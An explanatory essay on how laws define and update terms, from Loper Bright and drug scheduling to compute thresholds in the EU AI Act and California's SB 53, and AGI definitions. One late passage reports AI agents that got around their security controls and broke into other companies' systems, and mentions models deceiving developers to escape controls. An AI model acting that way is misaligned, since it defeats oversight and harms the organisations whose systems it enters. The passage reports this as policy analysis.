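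### When Congress leaves a term vague

Until 2024, an agency could also gain control of a definition because Congress had written it unclearly. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it, even if the court preferred another reading or the agency had changed its mind.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an ambiguity in a statute doesn't delegate authority to the agency, since Congress may not have thought of the question. Judges must find the statute's single best meaning, which was fixed when Congress enacted it. They may learn from the agency's view, particularly where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, but it does not bind them.

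Kagan, dissenting, thought Congress would usually want experts to fill such gaps. One of her examples was whether Washington State's gray squirrels, which live apart from others of their kind but differ little from them genetically, are a "distinct population segment". She doubted that judges were the right people to decide this. Roberts replied that courts routinely handle technical questions, with the parties there to explain them. That is a fair answer when the dispute is about what Congress meant, but it is less convincing for a phrase like this one, which has no settled meaning in biology.

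Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency authority to define a particular term, fill in the details of a scheme, or act within a flexible limit such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". For example, the 2008 disability amendments gave the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission express power over the definition of disability. A court reviewing an agency's use of such authority checks that the delegation is constitutional, determines its boundaries, and asks whether the agency gave good reasons for what it did within them.

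Two neighboring exemptions in federal wage law show how much the wording matters. Congress enacted both in 1974.

| Exemption | Wording | Who settles the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Companions for people too old or infirm to manage alone | "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary" | The labor secretary, within limits that courts enforce |
| Live-in domestic workers | "employed in domestic service in a household and who resides in such household" | The courts, unless a delegation elsewhere in the act reaches these words |

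In 1975 the Labor Department let agencies that supply home carers use both exemptions and so avoid paying overtime. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the department's rule for companions in 2007. In 2013 the department reversed itself because home care had grown into a large industry as fewer people moved into nursing homes. Americare, an Ohio company that mostly employs people to look after their own relatives, argued that the new rule was invalid under *Loper Bright*.

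The company lost in the Sixth Circuit's *U.S. Dep't of Labor v. Americare Healthcare Services* (2026). The parenthesis about the secretary's regulations, which had supported one rule in 2007, now supported the opposite one. The court added that an agency without such a delegation may be unable to change its position at all, because the statute's one best meaning stays the same when circumstances change. For scientific terms, the most important consequence of *Loper Bright* is that an agency relying only on an ambiguous word can no longer expect a court to accept a new reading because the science has changed.

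The live-in exemption was harder because it lacks that parenthesis. Two judges extended the delegation to it where the exemptions overlap. Judge John Bush saw no support for that in the text, but he would have reached the same result by applying the department's definition of "domestic service" wherever the phrase appears. He also thought that, without the 2007 precedent, a power to define terms describing workers would not let the department exclude a type of employer. Walker and Corcoran (2026), in *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on 'Loper Bright'*, advise companies to build on that argument. Under their approach, a general power to make "necessary" rules gives an agency no authority over definitions, and a specific power covers only the terms it names. In its *Application for an Extension of Time in Which to File a Petition* (2026), Americare Healthcare Services asked for until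 November 9 to seek Supreme Court review.

Early results suggest that express delegation helps agencies a great deal. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the ruling.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency's reading upheld |
|---|---|---|
| An older precedent settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
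| Congress had delegated discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 |

These figures probably exaggerate the value of the clause. The judges decided which cases belonged in the delegation row, and a judge who already favors the agency has a reason to find a delegation. Still, a drafter can remove much of the doubt about whether a statute delegates by writing the delegation into it.

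Groups that disagree about whether agencies should have the power to define statutory terms agree that explicit wording confers it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Legislative Drafter's Guide to Deference, Delegation, and Discretion after Loper Bright*, which is meant to limit agencies, tells drafters to avoid the phrase "as defined by the administrator/secretary". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* proposes standard wording to signal each delegation, its purpose and its limits. Standard wording would also help opponents of delegation, because courts could more safely treat its absence as a deliberate choice not to delegate.

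### Keeping up with chemists

Drug law has used most of these methods to define illegal drugs. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 defines them mainly by listing them in five schedules, with the strictest controls on Schedule I. The Attorney General can add a drug after weighing eight factors, including its potential for abuse, and giving the public notice and a hearing. The health secretary must first evaluate the scientific evidence and can veto the listing.

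Because of those safeguards, listing a new drug typically took six to twelve months, according to a Senate estimate that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cited in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Chemists used the delay to alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result legally, as the makers of delta-8 THC did decades later. In 1984 Congress therefore let the Attorney General temporarily put a drug in Schedule I to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General had to give 30 days' notice and review only three of the eight factors, and the health secretary had no veto. The order lasted a year and could be extended by six months if permanent listing was under way.

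Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were making a stimulant called Euphoria at home while it was under a temporary order. They argued that Congress had let the Attorney General create a crime. O'Connor wrote for a unanimous Court that the "imminent hazard" standard and the required findings limited that power enough. She left open whether Congress must give more guidance when an agency's rule carries criminal penalties, because this statute would pass a stricter test.

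The Toubys also complained that the same official could ban a drug and prosecute the people who made it. O'Connor replied that the Constitution divides power between the branches, not between officials in one branch. The statute barred courts from reviewing a temporary order directly, but a defendant could still challenge it at trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote separately that he considered the ability to bring such a challenge essential.

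Two years after creating temporary orders, Congress added a rule that needs no updating. Under the U.S. Code's *Treatment of Controlled Substance Analogues*, an analogue intended for human consumption counts as a Schedule I drug. Whether a substance is an analogue depends on whether its structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a listed drug.

The rule covers new molecules immediately, but sellers may not know which ones it covers. According to case notes archived by Erowid, a drug information website, a court dismissed charges over a drug called AET. Scientists disagreed about whether its structure was substantially similar to that of two listed drugs, so the judge found the definition unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET. Chemists can know the exact structures of two molecules and still disagree about whether they are similar, because the statute does not specify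 which differences count.

In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issued a temporary order covering every substance made by changing the fentanyl molecule in any of five ways, such as replacing one of its rings. Earlier temporary orders had generally named particular drugs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the class includes thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. Because of this, the DEA apparently could not make the findings required to list the whole class permanently.

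The order was due to lapse after two years, but Congress extended it in February 2020 and several more times. Congress then made the class permanent in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*, which became law on July 16, 2025. The Attorney General may publish a list of chemicals in the class, but a chemical that fits the definition is illegal even if the list omits it.

| Method | Who draws the line | What a maker can check beforehand | How the line moves |
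|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent listing | Attorney General, with the health secretary's veto | The drug's name | Full rulemaking |
| Temporary listing | Attorney General, in practice the DEA | The drug's name | 30 days' notice |
| Analogue rule | A court, case by case | Only a judgment of similarity | No amendment needed |
| Fentanyl class | Congress | The molecule's structure | New statute, or the DEA reclassifying one chemical at a time |

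The class definition gives a chemist much better notice than the analogue rule. But it uses structure as a proxy for danger, and the Congressional Research Service reports criticism that the class may include inactive chemicals and leaves out dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl. A 2019 bill would instead have covered every drug that activates the mu opioid receptor, through which morphine works. That definition is closer to the danger the law is meant to address, but a laboratory would have to test what each new molecule does, whereas the present definition requires knowing only its structure.

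Other bills would have created a quick way to release chemicals from control if they turned out to be harmless. Congress left that out, so the DEA must use its ordinary procedure for each one. Congress did make it easier to do the research needed to identify harmless chemicals. For federally funded and certain other studies, a scientist already registered to work with Schedule I or II drugs can begin work on a new one 30 days after notifying the Attorney General.

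### Borrowing someone else's standard

Congress and the DEA wrote the fentanyl definition themselves. When a legislature adopts a private body's text, it must also decide whether to adopt that body's future revisions.

A 1996 Pennsylvania law required injured workers who had received total disability benefits for two years to let a doctor rate their impairment using "the most recent edition" of the American Medical Association's guides. A rating below 50 percent moved them to partial disability, for which benefits stopped after 500 weeks. The fourth edition was current when the legislature voted. Mary Ann Protz, a school employee with a knee injury, was rated 10 percent impaired under the sixth edition.

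In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the state constitution did not allow a law requiring doctors to rate impairment using the latest edition of the American Medical Association's guides. The legislature had given the association no policy or procedure to follow, so a private body could change who lost benefits by revising its guides. The statute fixed the threshold at 50 percent impairment, but each new edition could change how badly hurt a worker had to be to reach it. Setting that level is a decision about how workers and employers share the cost of injuries, and doctors have no special authority over it.

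Federal law limits private power in a similar way. A private administrator projects the universal service fund's costs, and Consumers' Research challenged that arrangement too. The Supreme Court upheld it because the FCC makes the final decision and the projections cannot take effect without its approval. It did not matter how often the FCC disagreed with them. Pennsylvania could have done the same by having a state agency review and adopt each edition.

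The legislature instead passed a new law in 2018 that named the April 2009 printing of the sixth edition and lowered the threshold from 50 percent to 35 percent. This replaced dynamic incorporation with static incorporation. Elected legislators had now chosen both the scale and the threshold, but the association has since updated its guides, and Pennsylvania cannot use the updates without another vote.

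Kansas had chosen a static reference from the start, with a statute that named the sixth edition for injuries from 2015 onward. A delivery driver with a neck injury complained that this edition gave him a far lower rating than the fourth. In *Johnson v. U.S. Food Service* (2021), the Kansas Supreme Court upheld the law. It reasoned that the statute still required competent medical evidence of the impairment, so the guides were only a starting point for a doctor's opinion. On this reading, an outdated edition does less harm because a doctor can explain why it fits a patient badly, but two doctors can also more easily rate the same injury differently.

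Federal agencies usually cannot adopt future revisions of a private standard in advance. When an agency incorporates a standard into a regulation, government publishing rules limit the reference to the approved edition. Nevada's statute on death adopts future revisions of the neurologists' guidelines, which makes it closer to the clause struck down in Pennsylvania.

European legislators keep more control after they delegate. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission amend its "non-essential elements", but the law must set out the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. Parliament or the Council can revoke the power, or object before a particular change takes effect. The Commission has this kind of power over the numerical limits for gene-edited plants.

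Britain goes further and lets ministers amend Acts of Parliament by regulation. Lawyers call these Henry VIII powers, after that king's use of proclamations to legislate. One is the power to extend the definition of an embryo. Another, in the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, lets ministers add a drug to the statutory list after consulting an expert council. Both Houses must approve these changes, but they normally cannot amend the draft.

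Congress used to write comparable vetoes into statutes, but the Supreme Court struck them down in 1983. To overturn an agency's rule today, Congress must pass a measure and either obtain the President's signature or override a veto. US legislators who delegate a definition therefore give up more control than European legislators do.

### Deadlines for looking again

A power to change a definition is of little use if nobody exercises it, so laws may set a deadline for review. Some review clauses require an official only to study the definition and report by then, while others require a decision on whether to change it. Still others set an expiry date, which ends the definition unless someone renews it. The update clauses in recent AI laws differ in the same way.

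Reports are the easiest to ignore. The European Commission was seven and a half years late with its review of the nanomaterial definition.

The Endangered Species Act requires the government to review each listed species at least once every five years and determine whether its status should change. The agencies have missed this deadline for large groups of species at a time. Home builders sued over late reviews of 89 species, and in 2007 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the duty was mandatory. Conservation groups have also sued over late reviews.

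The agencies have a duty to decide whether a species should be reclassified, but in practice they have largely treated it as a duty to report. A finished review does not change a species' status, because reclassification requires a separate rule. In 2009 a review recommended moving California's arroyo toad from endangered to threatened. The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed the change in 2014, after a petition from the Pacific Legal Foundation, and withdrew the proposal in 2015.

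An expiry date does not ensure timely revision if the agency can keep extending it. The Social Security Administration pays benefits to people whose medical conditions prevent them from working, and it keeps listings of conditions severe enough to qualify without inquiry into what jobs a person could do. Each group of listings has an expiry date, which the agency can extend by publishing a short notice. When it rewrote the criteria for mental disorders in 1985, it set them to expire after only a few years. It then extended them repeatedly, and the next comprehensive revision took effect in January 2017. The neurological listings also went without a comprehensive revision from 1985 until 2016.

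The agency extends the dates because letting a listing lapse would hurt the most severely ill applicants, whom staff would then have to assess one by one, and nobody would gain from that. An expiry date creates pressure to revise a definition only if the official who can renew it would find losing it worse than the work of revising it. When renewal takes one notice, that official can keep the definition without revising it.

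The fentanyl order had a firmer expiry date, because the DEA had reached the limit of its own power and only Congress could extend the order. Congress therefore had to vote repeatedly, under the threat that thousands of potential opioids would leave Schedule I on a fixed day. The expiry date made elected members decide, but it did not improve the chemistry, since the definition Congress made permanent in 2025 was the one the DEA had written in 2018.

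For other applicants, the Social Security Administration must decide whether they could do a job that exists in significant numbers. Its main source on job requirements has been the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the Labor Department last updated in 1991 and then abandoned for an online database. The database lacked details that disability examiners needed, so they kept using the old book. In the 2020s, they could still tell an applicant to look for work as a nut sorter or a dowel inspector. In June 2024 the agency stopped using 114 of the dictionary's occupations to deny claims, but it had not yet replaced the book, despite more than a decade of work on a new survey with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. When an outside body stops revising its text, a dynamic reference to that text becomes as outdated as a static one.

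Air pollution law has the best record of these examples. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air quality standards every five years and revise them as appropriate. The agency has often been late, but anyone can sue to enforce the deadline. After the American Lung Association sued, a judge ordered the agency in 1994 to finish its review of particle pollution. The agency set the first limits on fine particles in 1997 and tightened the annual limit in 2012 under another court deadline. The judges set only the deadlines and let the agency choose the limits. The agency had to publish its decision and the reasons for it, and opponents could then challenge the decision in court.

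## How AI laws define general-purpose and frontier models

The EU and California both use a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to identify the AI models that need extra rules. The European Commission can change the EU threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects. In California, a department sends the legislature a report each year, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

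### What "infers" leaves out

The EU rules start from a much wider category, the AI system, which is defined without a numerical threshold. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, agreed on a definition in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The revised text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input ..." such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

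The EU AI Act of 2024 uses almost the same words. It adds that a system "may" adapt after deployment, so a system that never changes after release still counts. The Commission's first draft instead listed techniques in an annex, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistics. Legislators dropped the list, which would have needed a new entry for each new technique.

That leaves the word "infers" to separate AI from ordinary software. According to the Act's preamble, the definition should not cover systems that automatically carry out rules written solely by people. A payroll program that looks up a tax rate applies a rule somebody wrote, whereas a spam filter infers if it derived its rule from thousands of sorted messages.

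The test is less clear for older kinds of AI. The preamble also counts systems that draw inferences from knowledge people have encoded, so a medical program that chains together hundreds of rules written by doctors is probably an AI system. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines that exclude, among other things, chess programs built on classical heuristics and some uses of linear regression. The Commission acknowledges that these regression models can infer, but treats them as basic data processing. A system can therefore infer and still fall outside the Commission's reading of the definition, though the guidelines don't bind the courts. This matters to a company whose software ranks job applicants with a simple statistical formula, because hiring is one of the uses on which the Act places heavy duties.

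### General purpose and systemic risk

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. It defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. The definition excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

Each positive condition is a matter of degree, so a company could not tell from the law's text when its model became general-purpose. In July 2025 the Commission said in guidelines that it would normally treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

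A common approximation shows what such numbers mean. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The Act's preamble mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and the Commission chose a matching compute figure of 10^23 operations, which is about what it takes to train a model of that size on 17 trillion tokens. With the same amount of data, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 10^25 operations, and one with a trillion needs 10^26. The 10^23 figure is only an indication. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 10^24 operations to train but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

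Providers have further duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, if their model poses "systemic risk". The main test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Compute serves only as evidence of these capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The preamble counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the generation of synthetic training data toward the total.

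The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

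The Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would do this by delegated act, the same procedure it can use to change the limits on gene-edited plants.

The compute threshold partly fixes a weakness in the capability test. A model that matched the best in the world in 2026 may be far behind by 2028, yet it will be just as able to help somebody build a weapon. Read literally, the definition of high-impact capabilities would no longer include it. The compute presumption would still apply, since the amount of compute used in training doesn't change, but the provider could try to rebut it by pointing to stronger models released since.

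### California gives up the power to update

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to LegiPlex, a legislative database, it would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from January 2027. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations. The agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million floor would have stayed in the statute.

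The bill's text from the California Legislature also required anyone operating a large computing cluster, such as a cloud company, to have procedures for customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, including assessing what the customer meant to do with it. Someone other than the developer would therefore have known roughly how much compute a training run used.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

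SB 53 applies to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for general use. The California Department of Technology sets out the three definitions that build on this term:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
- A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
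- A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Suppose a startup takes another company's model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it with a thousandth as much compute. Under SB 53, the result seems to be a frontier model, because the original training run counts toward the threshold. But the startup is probably not a frontier developer, because it did not use 10^26 operations itself. SB 53 is less clear on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. It doesn't mention the compute used to produce those outputs, so a distilled model may fall below the threshold even if the larger model was far above it.

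A California State Assembly committee later added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill to spare small startups, and legislators then raised it to $500 million. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a detailed safety framework.

Legislators also removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. A September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments replaced this power with an annual report to the legislature. In contrast, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned from outside experts after his veto, favored rules that could be updated. BCLP's *From veto to victory*, a law firm's note on SB 53, quotes the experts' March 2025 draft as calling for thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated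 to avoid ossification".

BCLP thought the annual report would keep the law current. It can do so only if legislators act on it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives the wording of the review clause, which requires the Department of Technology to recommend whether and how to update the three definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must take five things into account:

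- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies
- how far developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to determine who and what is covered
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

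Compute fits the third factor better than any test of capability does, because a developer plans its compute before training but learns what a model can do only afterwards. Compute fits the fifth factor less easily, because usually only the developer has a complete record of the compute used.

The department took public comments until June 1, 2026. In August, California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed due dates as late as 2039 and showed that no report had been filed.

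### New York, Illinois and a wider comparison

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, and any model distilled from such a model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely, with a revenue test of $500 million. Illinois has since enacted its own law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that SB 53 inspired both laws.

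| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Other tests | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, as a rebuttable presumption | The Commission can designate models below it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | A state agency, with a board's approval |
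| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | The legislature, after an annual report |
| New York's bill as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Compute cost over $100 million, or $5 million if distilled | The legislature |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that followed existing industry practice had become law. The delegated definition disappeared along with SB 1047's tougher duties, but a legislature could impose light duties and still let an agency decide which models they cover. Delegating that decision takes little drafting. The text of a proposed ballot initiative, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses 10^26 operations "or the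 adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation".

### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the fullest case for using compute in this way. Research on scaling had shown that models trained with more compute predict text better, and better prediction had generally brought broader abilities. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and measure it at almost no cost. A developer who cuts compute to escape the law normally ends up with a weaker model, which discourages evasion.

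Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve as a first filter for deciding which developers should notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine what precautions to require, since they did not think compute could show that a model was dangerous. They also expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. The EU presumption follows this advice fairly closely, but SB 53 excludes models below 10^26 operations from its category, whatever their abilities.

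Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, criticized the proxy the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and pointed to small recent models that outperformed much larger old ones. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B. By the six-operations rule, training Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a fifth of Falcon's roughly 3.8 × 10^24. Hooker also noted that developers can improve a finished model by letting it use more compute when it answers, which a count of training compute leaves out. She recommended thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and an index that combines several measures of risk.

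Hooker's examples show that a fixed compute threshold will go out of date. They don't refute Heim and Koessler, who needed compute to track capability only among models of about the same age. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* identifies a further problem with how compute is counted. When EU legislators were drafting the AI Act, pretraining (the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text) made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and long training in reasoning, and regulators often leave some of that compute out of the count. Two companies could therefore build equally capable models and report very different totals.

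### How many models cross the line

Training budgets have also been growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90 percent intervals). They forecast that a relative threshold, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year throughout the period. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

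A law can cover many models and still be well targeted. If 100 models can each help somebody attack a power grid, a law against that danger should cover all 100. Kumar and Manning's forecast shows the regulator's workload, but not how much of it would be wasted. The relative threshold keeps the workload steady by dropping older models from coverage as the largest training runs grow, whether or not those models have become safer.

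### The December 2026 disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that most models it had released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent progress, though compute remained perhaps the most important resource for research. The post was mainly about pretraining loss, another possible measure of progress.

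backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the figure includes the stages after pretraining. That matters in California, where SB 53 counts them too. A commenter there thought the disclosure was consistent with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most powerful lines, having used more than 10^26.

A model can therefore advance the frontier of AI without being a "frontier model" in California. Under the review clause, the Department of Technology is to seek a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and by that standard the current definition is already too narrow. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if any of its models has crossed the threshold. But duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report on its release, do not cover models below the threshold.

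Public estimates of the compute used to train Claude had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If specialists could not tell whether a well-known model was above the compute threshold, a regulator relying on public information could not have told either. SB 53 has no duty comparable to the one SB 1047 would have placed on cloud companies.

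McCandlish said that Anthropic had called a threshold of 10^26 training operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

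### How fast the number loses its meaning

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability, and uses that scale to estimate that training was becoming about six times more efficient each year. If that rate continues, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability after t years is the original amount divided by 6^t.

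| Years after a law sets its threshold | Compute needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At this rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. Newsom signed SB 53 some 14 months before Anthropic's disclosure, so by then a model needed only about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to match what had taken 10^26 at the signing. Anthropic's proposal would roughly restore the original threshold without making it stricter. The calculation depends heavily on the rate. If efficiency tripled each year, a tenfold fall would take 25 months. The scale also measures general ability on benchmarks, and the compute needed for a specific dangerous ability, such as helping with a biological weapon, may fall faster or slower.

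Lawmakers who update a compute threshold therefore have to decide whether to raise or lower it. In the 1990s, officials kept raising the export threshold for computers because ordinary office machines were crossing it. Growing training budgets give AI regulators the same reason to raise their thresholds, but better algorithms are a reason to lower them. The right direction depends on the law's purpose. A law about the most advanced models should raise its threshold to keep pace with the largest or most capable ones. If the aim is to catch every model that could cause a catastrophe, the threshold should fall as such models become cheaper to train.

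SB 53 is partly about the frontier, which its review clause mentions, but mainly about catastrophic risk. In a finding reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" might one day pose such a risk, and that it might then need to pass another law. The Department of Technology has no instruction on which purpose should take priority.

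On December 7, 2026, before the department's first report was due, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations and place independent evaluators inside AI companies (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Most California bills take effect the January after they pass, so if AB 1 passes in 2027, it will probably take effect in January 2028. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, about 1.4 × 10^24 operations will by then be enough to match a model that took 10^25 when the bill was introduced. In the EU, Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a new threshold, and at the same rate the compute needed would fall by about a third in that time.

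### A second definition in the way

In 2026, AI agents at several companies got around their security controls and broke into other companies' systems. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI's models. McCandlish blamed the law's compute threshold for excluding an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

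Lowering the threshold might not have been enough. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but these include loss of control of a frontier model only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that physically harmed nobody could meet neither condition, even if the model had used 10^27 operations.

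Newsom concentrated on this second definition. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed in September, he asked officials how to widen the definition of a reportable incident to include the recent losses of control, and did not mention the compute threshold. The recommendations that followed, summarized in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), included broader incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature widens the definition of an incident but leaves the threshold at 10^26, a developer still won't have to report a break-in by one of the Claude models below it.

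## Legal definitions of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

A law can set a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do instead of the compute used to train it. Most proposals use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can do the range of mental work that people can do, and superintelligence means AI that does it better than people. Researchers disagree about both concepts, so two people can accept every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

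### Three definitions and one model

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a scale that compares AI systems with skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A general system must reach its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers put the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level, "emerging". They did not settle which tasks to count, so two evaluators could place the same system at different levels.

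*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities to test, drawn from research on human intelligence, and each counts for 10 percent of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

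Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. This sets a low standard for each task, but failing even one ordinary task counts against the agent.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, and these definitions would probably classify it differently from one another. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it second among all models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It is therefore probably at least competent on DeepMind's scale, the level that Morris and colleagues thought closest to the usual idea of AGI. But Artificial Analysis also found that Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues give six points for not making up facts, and GPT-5 earned none of them. If Astra also earns none, and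 still cannot store lasting memories, it can score at most 84 percent under their definition. After Astra's release, Legg still treated Minimal AGI as yet to come, and put the chance of its arriving before 2028 at about 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had billions of dollars at stake in the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the companies' original partnership, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, which let the board limit its own investor's rights. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which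 AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants could apply that test, but profit depends on prices and competitors as well as on what a system can do.

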